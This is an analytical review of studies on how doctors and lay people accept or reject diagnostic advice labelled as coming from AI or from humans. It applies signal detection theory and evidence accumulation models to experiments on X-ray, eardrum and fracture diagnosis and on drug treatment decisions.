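Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, a guide for British health workers on clinical reasoning and decision making, notes that some existing hospital workflows use readers who work independently of each other, with a set process for resolving disagreements. The guide argues that AI will be less likely to bias clinicians if hospitals fit it into workflows like these.

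### Agreeing takes less work

In 2021 the researchers asked physicians "Do you agree with [primary diagnosis] as the primary diagnosis", and two of the three possible answers began with "Yes". This format could produce agreement whatever a physician thought of the source. People tend to say yes when asked whether they agree, which survey researchers call acquiescence. A physician with doubts could also compromise by agreeing with a slight modification, which still counted as accepting the diagnosis. A physician who suspected that the diagnosis was wrong but didn't know the right one had no good way to answer, because saying no meant proposing something else, perhaps with even less confidence.

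If this happened often, the lower ratings reflected sincere doubts that the physicians' choice of diagnosis couldn't show. Those doubts should then have lowered the physicians' confidence. Physicians did report less confidence when they followed wrong advice, and among radiologists the rating of the advice correlated 0.43 with confidence in the diagnosis. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, since a difficult X-ray would lower both the rating and the confidence.

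Researchers could test whether the question format matters by randomly assigning radiologists to one of three formats. Some would answer yes or no to whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, others would write their own diagnosis, and others would give the probability that the suggestion was right. If the AI label lowered the probabilities but not the number of yes answers, the format would explain much of the gap between ratings and decisions.

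Two studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues suggest that effort and wording affect how readily clinicians accept advice. In one, time limits made physicians' unaided diagnoses worse, but physicians with AI support did as well as those without a time limit, because they relied on the AI. In the other, clinicians agreed with AI more when it gave instructions than when it gave neutral information.

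However, clinicians don't always follow advice uncritically. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians AI advice, much of it poor, on six difficult treatment decisions. Physicians given simple, direct recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendations and 42.9% among physicians given less directive advice. So direct recommendations don't necessarily make people stop thinking, at least when the recommendations are often bad and the physicians know the subject well. In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, three quarters of the advice was right, which gave physicians less reason to resist it.

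The question format also can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors chose their own doses and never had to say whether they agreed with the AI, yet their attitudes had little to do with what they prescribed.

### Studies in which attitudes predicted acceptance

The strongest opposing claim comes from Jackson and colleagues, who report that in 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' attitudes toward AI predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. If that is right, the gap in the 2021 experiment is an exception that needs a separate explanation.

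But the count is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the 11 studies appear to have measured clinicians' confidence in their own ability, which is not an attitude toward AI. Someone who is sure of a diagnosis has a good reason to keep it, whoever disagrees. The 11 also seem to include the 2021 X-ray experiment, in which the researchers detected no effect of the label on diagnoses. The review names only the study by Nagendran and colleagues as finding that attitudes did not affect decisions, so the 2021 experiment seems to be wrongly counted among the 10 that support the pattern.

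The review also cites two studies as evidence that clinicians accept advice more often when they think it came from a human, but only one supports this. In the 2023 X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians agreed with the advice more often when it was labelled as coming from AI. An earlier experiment by Cabitza on second opinions does support the claim, since doctors showed what Cabitza called a "prejudice against the machine". Cabitza and colleagues later cited that experiment as evidence that novices are less prejudiced than experts in their diagnostic choices.

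That leaves one study, not two, with more acceptance under a human label. In two other studies in the review, which were unrelated to labels, clinicians with negative attitudes agreed with AI less often. One of these, an experiment with dermatologists, also found that those with more trust in technology agreed with the AI more. So attitudes sometimes carry over into decisions, but the evidence is a handful of studies with mixed results.

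The review found a similar gap between attitudes and actions among experts. They trusted AI less, or found it less helpful, in 4 of the 5 studies that measured attitudes, but agreed with its recommendations less often in only 5 of the 10 studies that measured actions. Experts' scepticism might therefore often leave their decisions unchanged, though these are mostly different studies on different tasks, and counting them ignores how large each one was. Few studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together, so it is hard to tell whether sceptical clinicians rejected more advice.

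### When ratings and decisions move together

Ratings and decisions seem most likely to change together when the label changes how often people expect the source to be right. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which they told participants different accuracy rates for the same AI, while its real accuracy stayed the same. Participants followed the AI more when they thought it was highly accurate. They lacked the expertise to check the AI, so its stated accuracy was one of the few things they could go on.

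The 2021 X-ray experiment removed most of the label's information about accuracy by describing both sources as on a par with experts. That left radiologists' feelings about software apart from its accuracy, and it makes sense that these would affect their answers about consulting CHEST-AI again more than their diagnoses. If a hospital introduced an AI system as less accurate than its radiologists, both ratings and acceptance of its advice would probably fall.

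The gap also appears when people prefer AI. In another face-matching study that Kokje and colleagues cite, by Howard and colleagues, participants trusted an AI's judgement more than another person's but performed about equally well with either. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from doctors' reluctance to admit that they rely on software. However, Carragher and colleagues found that lay participants who trusted automation more, or who trusted the AI more than a human at face matching, gained more from its help.

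The kind of response being measured probably matters too. Lay readers of medical advice said they were less willing to follow it when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they were about as likely to save a link to the service. Stated willingness is an opinion about the advice, so it isn't surprising that it changed along with their other opinions. A decision such as a radiologist's diagnosis depends on what the film shows, whether another diagnosis comes to mind and how much time is left, as well as on any mild dislike of the source.

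## How to tell checking the content from discounting the label

To tell checking from discounting, researchers need to know how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice under each label. A radiologist's decisions could change because she accepts less of everything labelled AI, or because she goes back to the X-ray and finds a mistake, so a change in decisions alone doesn't show that she checked the advice.

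### Three things an AI label could do

In indiscriminate discounting, a doctor finds any diagnosis slightly less convincing when it is labelled as coming from an AI. Her ratings of right and wrong advice fall by the same amount, and she accepts less of both. The radiologists' ratings in 2021 followed this pattern, though their decisions may not have.

The label could instead make a clinician check the advice more carefully. She would then reject more wrong advice because she had found the fault in it, but still accept right advice. This is selective rejection. Her ratings of wrong advice should fall, while her ratings of right advice should stay the same or rise.

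Some psychological theory supports this possibility, since people may think more carefully about a claim when they distrust its source. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where people discussed hard reasoning questions with an AI assistant. They predicted that an assistant with a record of bad advice would make people evaluate its next claim more independently, which would give true claims a larger advantage over false ones. Over four experiments, though, they found only limited evidence that true claims persuaded people more than false ones at all, and the advantage appeared only when participants were already very confident in their answers. This is not too surprising, because students who tried out the questions got only 47% right with two options to choose from, so even people whose distrust motivated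 them to check a claim mostly had little knowledge to check it against.

The remaining possibility is that distrust makes the doctor reject only correct advice. If a radiologist and her adviser both miss a collapsed lung, she will accept the wrong diagnosis whoever wrote it, because it matches what she sees. She needs to trust the source only when its advice includes something she hasn't seen, and if the source is good, that advice is usually right. Distrust would then make her reject correct advice without protecting her from errors she shares with the adviser. The psychiatrists' ratings of treatment recommendations fit this pattern somewhat, since the AI label clearly lowered ratings only for correct recommendations, although the floor effect may explain that.

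### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory uses one number to measure how well people tell right advice from wrong and another to measure how readily they accept advice in general. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI advice in *Beyond AI advice*, following a proposal by Langer and colleagues.

Suppose a doctor accepts advice whenever it seems convincing enough. Correct advice seems more convincing than wrong advice on average, but not always, so she will accept some wrong advice and reject some correct advice. Her results depend on how well she can tell the two apart and on where she sets her cutoff for accepting advice.

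Let H be the share of right advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also uses, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the bell curve (the standard normal distribution) that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. Ninety percent lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so z(0.9) is 1.28 and, by symmetry, z(0.1) is −1.28.

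Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), measures how well the doctor tells right advice from wrong advice. It is 0 if she accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. Bias, c, is the position of her cutoff for accepting advice. A negative c means she tends to accept advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means she tends to reject it.

The figures below are invented. They show how each kind of AI label would affect a group that accepts 90% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice under a human label. The last column gives the share of correct diagnoses if three quarters of the advice is correct and every rejection of wrong advice counts as a correct diagnosis, as in the 2021 scoring.

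| Invented pattern | H | F | d′ | c | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 80% |
| AI label, indiscriminate discounting | 84% | 38% | 1.28 | −0.34 | 78% |
| AI label, closer checking | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 85% |
| AI label, distrust that costs only right advice | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 | 65% |

In the row for indiscriminate discounting, the label only raises the cutoff for accepting advice. d′ is unchanged, so people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. The raw percentages can mislead here because acceptance falls by 12 points for wrong advice and only 6 for right advice, which looks as if the label helped people catch mistakes. The drops differ because the group accepted nearly all of the right advice to begin with. Most of it lay well above the cutoff, where a small shift doesn't affect it, whereas half of the wrong advice was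 already near or below the cutoff.

Overall accuracy can mislead too, because it can rise without anyone checking the advice. If only half of the advice had been right, indiscriminate discounting would have raised the share of correct diagnoses from 70% to 73%. Discounting isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Berger and colleagues make the general point that people should lean toward accepting advice when the AI is more accurate than they are, and toward rejecting it when the AI is less accurate.

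The formulas require both H and F, so they don't apply to the second X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which included only correct advice and therefore provides no F.

### The 2021 physicians

The acceptance rates in the 2021 X-ray experiment, with both labels pooled, give the following values.

| Arithmetic from the published shares | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
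| H, acceptance of right advice | 90% | 75% |
| F, acceptance of wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| d′ | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| c | −0.65 | −0.50 |

The 95% interval for each d′ is about ±0.2, assuming the answers are independent. The radiologists were therefore much better at telling right advice from wrong than the other physicians, who were only a little better than chance. Both groups leaned toward accepting advice, the radiologists slightly more.

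The other physicians were marked correct in 66% of cases. They would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the advice, because three quarters of it was right. The radiologists scored 80%, so their judgement did add something. But neither group knew how much of the advice was right, and always agreeing would be a bad policy in a hospital, where wrong advice could harm patients.

Two pieces of wrong advice per person are too few to calculate a useful d′ for each doctor. Most radiologists accepted both or neither, which makes F equal to 1 or 0, and z is infinite at both. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds half an acceptance to the count and one to the number of cases. Here the correction would be misleading. A physician who accepted all eight pieces of advice would get an H of 6.5/7 and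 an F of 2.5/3, and so a d′ of about 0.5, despite not having distinguished right advice from wrong. That is higher than the pooled figure for the internal and emergency physicians.

Pooling hides differences between doctors, and it also hides the label, which is the main interest here. Until someone counts the accepted advice by label in the team's open data, the regression that Gaube and colleagues published allows an estimate. If one reads its coefficients as before and splits the label's effects around the pooled rates, the result is:

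| Estimate from the regression coefficients | Radiologists, d′ | Radiologists, c | Other physicians, d′ | Other physicians, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline label | 1.2 | −0.70 | 0.34 | −0.57 |
| Other label | 1.4 | −0.60 | 0.41 | −0.42 |

The coding can be checked against the published coefficient for the correctness of the advice among radiologists, which is 2.39. These estimates imply 2.38. But it is uncertain which label was the baseline, so either row could be the one for the AI label.

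For the other physicians, the difference is mostly in c, so if it is real, it looks like they discounted one source or the other indiscriminately.

The radiologists' difference of about 0.2 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

A better test would need more cases per radiologist, but no more radiologists. Suppose it had to detect a difference of 0.3 in d′, equivalent to acceptance of wrong advice falling from 50% to 38%. If a quarter of the advice were wrong, this would take about 440 pieces of wrong advice and 1,330 pieces of right advice under each label (my calculation, treating answers as independent). About 45 radiologists per label could provide that by reading 40 X-rays each. The number of radiologists needed would be higher in practice because one radiologist's answers will resemble each other, but the 2021 experiment included 138.

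The formulas also assume that right and wrong advice vary equally in how convincing they are. One pair of rates can't test that, and if the assumption is false, changing only the cutoff will change d′. Gaube and colleagues asked physicians to rate how much they agreed with the findings on a 7-point scale. Treating each step between points as a possible cutoff would give six pairs of rates for each label, and would show whether physicians separated right advice from wrong better under one label at every cutoff.

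### Advice that contradicts a first diagnosis

The radiologists' d′ of 1.3 shows that they knew something about the X-rays, but they may not have evaluated the advice itself. A radiologist who only compared the advice with her own diagnosis would also have a high d′. Only cases where the advice contradicts her first opinion show how she uses it.

Berger and colleagues looked at disagreements between people and AI in ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. Two of the datasets came from dermatologists judging skin lesions and two from doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies, while the others included lay people judging hotel reviews, headlines and videos. Every decision was between two options, so when a person and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and kept their own answer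 in 80% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong.

These rates imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, a bias toward rejecting the advice. Physicians in the 2021 data leaned toward accepting it, but the two results don't conflict. The 2021 physicians hadn't given their own opinion first, and their acceptances included all the cases where they would have made the same diagnosis anyway. People who disagree with an AI after giving their own answer mostly keep that answer, whether or not they should.

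A high rate of rejecting wrong advice can reflect stubbornness rather than scrutiny. The people who rejected 80% of the wrong advice also rejected 66% of the right advice. Berger and colleagues also found no systematic difference in these respects between people who performed well without help and people who performed badly, so being good at the task doesn't automatically make someone good at knowing when to accept advice. Explanations from the AI didn't clearly raise sensitivity across the datasets either.

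One proposal avoids the problem by having the AI and a first person judge the case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides without knowing what either said. In a simulation using existing data, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than letting people see the AI's advice. The gain came from cases where the AI was right, because the second person rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers. A label can't sway blind tie-breakers, but they make the same mistakes as other people. A second person was also needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

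In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), three professors of otology (ear medicine), five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums as showing a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs again, with predictions from an AI system that was right on 95 of them. The AI gave no explanation or confidence level with its diagnoses.

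The AI made its own errors here, whereas in the label experiments the researchers wrote the wrong advice. Because it was wrong on only five photographs, one can estimate how often the clinicians accepted its right and wrong advice when it contradicted their first diagnosis. A clinician who rejected the AI's diagnosis and was right must have rejected a wrong one. A clinician who rejected it and was still wrong may have rejected either a correct diagnosis or a different mistake, so these estimates are ranges.

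| When the first diagnosis differed from the AI's | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after rejecting it | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 8 of 48 (16.7%) |
| H (arithmetic) | 76–79% | 90–94% | 82–85% |
| F (arithmetic) | 13–15% | 20–26% | 36–53% |
| d′ (arithmetic) | 1.7–1.9 | 1.9–2.4 | 0.8–1.4 |

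The professors were the most sceptical, but they were partly selective about which advice they rejected. The AI was wrong in at most 15 of their 76 disagreements with it, so if they had rejected its advice at random and kept their first diagnosis, they would have been right at most 20% of the time. When they did reject it, they were right 42% of the time, so more than half of their rejections still led to a wrong diagnosis.

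The senior residents accepted far more of the AI's advice than the professors did, and were right about as often when they rejected it. By rejecting more, the professors caught a somewhat larger share of the AI's mistakes, but they also rejected more than a fifth of its valid corrections, while the senior residents rejected fewer than a tenth. In signal detection terms, the professors had a similar d′ but a higher cutoff for accepting advice. With the AI's help, the senior residents were more accurate than the professors (93.8% against 89.7%, p = 0.03), although without it they had been well behind (65.0% against 78.7%).

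So the professors' reluctance seems to reflect a general preference for their own opinion more than a better ability to spot the AI's mistakes. But the evidence comes from only three professors and 26 rejections, and every estimate of F depends on the same five photographs. One stubborn professor could account for much of the difference.

The first diagnoses are also less informative because clinicians made them three months before the second ones. Clinicians gave up a correct first diagnosis 46 times, and in 33 of those cases the AI had given the same diagnosis. Its advice can hardly have caused these changes, so the clinicians must have seen the photograph differently the second time. Some of the cases counted as accepting the AI's advice were probably also changes of mind that the advice didn't cause, and the residents may have learned something in the meantime. Yi and colleagues acknowledge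 that the fixed order makes it impossible to separate the AI's effect from learning or memory.

The study also cannot show whether the AI label made any difference, because no group received the same predictions under a human label. The professors might have been just as unwilling to defer to a colleague. This is a serious possibility, because the national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues studied gave little weight to advice from either source.

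The clinicians had up to a minute for each photograph but took a median of three seconds, both with and without the AI's prediction. If they were checking the AI's advice, they did so very quickly.

### How long people take to answer

Response times can reveal caution that doesn't change the answer. Psychologists interpret them with evidence accumulation models, which treat a quick decision as a race between the possible answers. Someone asked whether they agree with a piece of advice gathers evidence for "agree" and "disagree" at the same time, and gives whichever answer first collects enough.

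In this model, four quantities determine which answer a person gives and how long they take. The accumulation rate is how fast evidence for an answer builds up, and it is higher when the evidence is clear. The threshold is how much evidence the person requires, and a higher one makes answers slower but usually more accurate. The starting point can give one answer a lead before any evidence comes in. The fourth quantity is the time spent seeing the picture and pressing the key. By fitting the model to how often people gave each answer and how long they took, researchers can estimate which of these quantities a label changes.

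The patterns described earlier would affect decisions in different ways. Someone who discounts AI advice indiscriminately would start out leaning less toward "agree". Someone who thinks AI advice is unreliable might gather evidence for it more slowly. Someone who checks more carefully would need more evidence before either agreeing or disagreeing.

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, ran two experiments of this kind with 46 lay participants each. Participants saw X-rays of arms, legs, hands and feet, half of them with a fracture, together with advice such as "AI: Fractured". They pressed one key to agree and another to disagree. Each participant judged 196 images with advice labelled as coming from an AI and the same 196 with advice labelled as coming from humans, in separate blocks. In the first experiment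 the humans were other participants, and in the second they were trained radiologists. The advice was right about 65% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

| Result | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | Other participants | Trained radiologists |
| Extra time to answer under the AI label | 90 ms | 47 ms |
| Agreement with right advice | 82% | 84% |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 26% | 22% |
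| Effect of the label on agreement | None detected | 88% for AI against 92% for radiologists, only on right advice about images without a fracture |

According to the model, the delay arose because participants set a higher threshold for advice from an AI. When the advice was right, the threshold for agreeing in the first experiment was 3.51 units for human advice and 3.90 for AI advice, and evidence accumulated at about 4 units per second. Dividing the 0.39-unit difference by that rate gives about 97 milliseconds, close to the observed delay. Reading the label didn't cause the delay, since "AI" is shorter than "Other participants" or "Radiologists".

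The evidence for a higher threshold was strong for some answers and weak for others. In the first experiment, the model's estimated probability that the threshold for agreeing with right advice was higher under the AI label was 99%. In the second, that probability was 82%, and the probability for disagreeing with right advice was only 31%, which slightly favours a lower threshold. The delay was also shorter in the second experiment, although van Maanen and colleagues had introduced the radiologists to make people more averse to the AI by comparison.

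Evidence accumulated at almost the same rate under both labels in both experiments. People also started out leaning toward agreeing with the advice, equally under both labels, and this initial bias was 5 to 30 times the size of the label's effect.

Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion comes from caution, not from a belief that AI is less reliable. Their experiment comes closest of these to showing that an AI label makes people check more, because participants took longer to decide when advice was labelled as AI. But they didn't learn from the image any faster, and the extra time, less than a tenth of a second, didn't help them reject wrong advice. The only difference in agreement was a drawback, as they agreed with right advice four points less often. If the AI label made people check more, the effect was too small to matter here.

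The images may have been too easy for caution to help. The researchers chose the 98 fractures that were easiest to see, and the untrained participants had a d′ of about 1.6 and 1.8 (calculated for this report), higher than the radiologists' 1.3 in the 2021 study. They weren't necessarily better at reading X-rays, because Gaube and colleagues had chosen cases that trained readers are prone to misread. Values of d′ can be compared between labels on the same cases, but not directly between different tasks.

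There are good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to experts. Participants had a second or two to decide, and those who were slow saw a message telling them to hurry. In the model, evidence flows steadily from one glance at a picture, whereas a radiologist reading a chest X-ray decides where to look next, changes the contrast and compares both lungs. More caution might lead her to examine an area she had skipped, which could reveal something new. In the model's terms, expertise should raise the rate at which she gathers evidence, and a suspicious expert might raise it further by looking in the right places. Untrained participants can't do that, however suspicious they are. But experts may also feel sooner that they have seen enough, and the three-second readings of eardrums suggest that they sometimes do.

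### Whether doctors learn from outcomes

Doctors can also check advice against what happens to their patients, which can reveal errors they missed at the time. Sometimes this is the only check available, for example with a new drug.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians recruited online. The physicians treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. They read that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered.

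The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever group they were in. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 (70 minus 20) for both groups in the first experiment and 0 for both in the second.

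| Result | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, share given the drug | 89% | 56% | Same for both |
| Experiment 1, rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, share given the drug | 78% | 37% | Same for both |
| Experiment 2, rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians kept following the classification, and after 60 patients most of them still believed it. Their own treatment choices helped to make the AI look right. In the first experiment, a physician who followed the average pattern would have treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the other 30. About 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would then have recovered (arithmetic). The drug worked equally well for both groups, but she would have seen more recoveries where the AI had predicted them.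 To discover the mistake, she would have had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and only about three of the patients labelled highly sensitive would have gone untreated.

This kind of error is hard to catch through general scepticism. Neither physicians' attitudes toward AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was significantly affected how often they gave the drug. To test the classification, they needed to withhold the drug from some patients who were supposed to benefit, which a doctor in a real hospital may have ethical reasons not to do.

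Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have behaved sensibly. They knew nothing about the disease, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers also didn't tell them whether anyone had validated the AI, so many probably assumed someone had. This is a fair defence of their prescribing but a weaker one of their ratings in the second experiment, because they rated a useless drug at about 47 to 68 after seeing patients recover just as often without it.

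Clear feedback may help people judge advice more than seeing many patients recover. Jones and colleagues told some of their participants the right answer after each conversation with the AI assistant. Those participants later followed the advice 67% of the time if the assistant had been consistently right and 21% of the time if it had been consistently wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants did not follow the assistant more often when it had a good record. But researchers can reveal the right answer to a reasoning question straight away, whereas a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, so even an attentive doctor gets only a weak hint about whether the advice was good.

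Neither the drug experiments nor the eardrum study included the same advice under a human label. The drug experiments also used only wrong classifications, so they can't show whether physicians would have followed a valid one more closely. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among lay people, using a classification that they didn't attribute to an AI. So the physicians may have been deferring to the classification itself, and might have done the same if a colleague had drawn it up.
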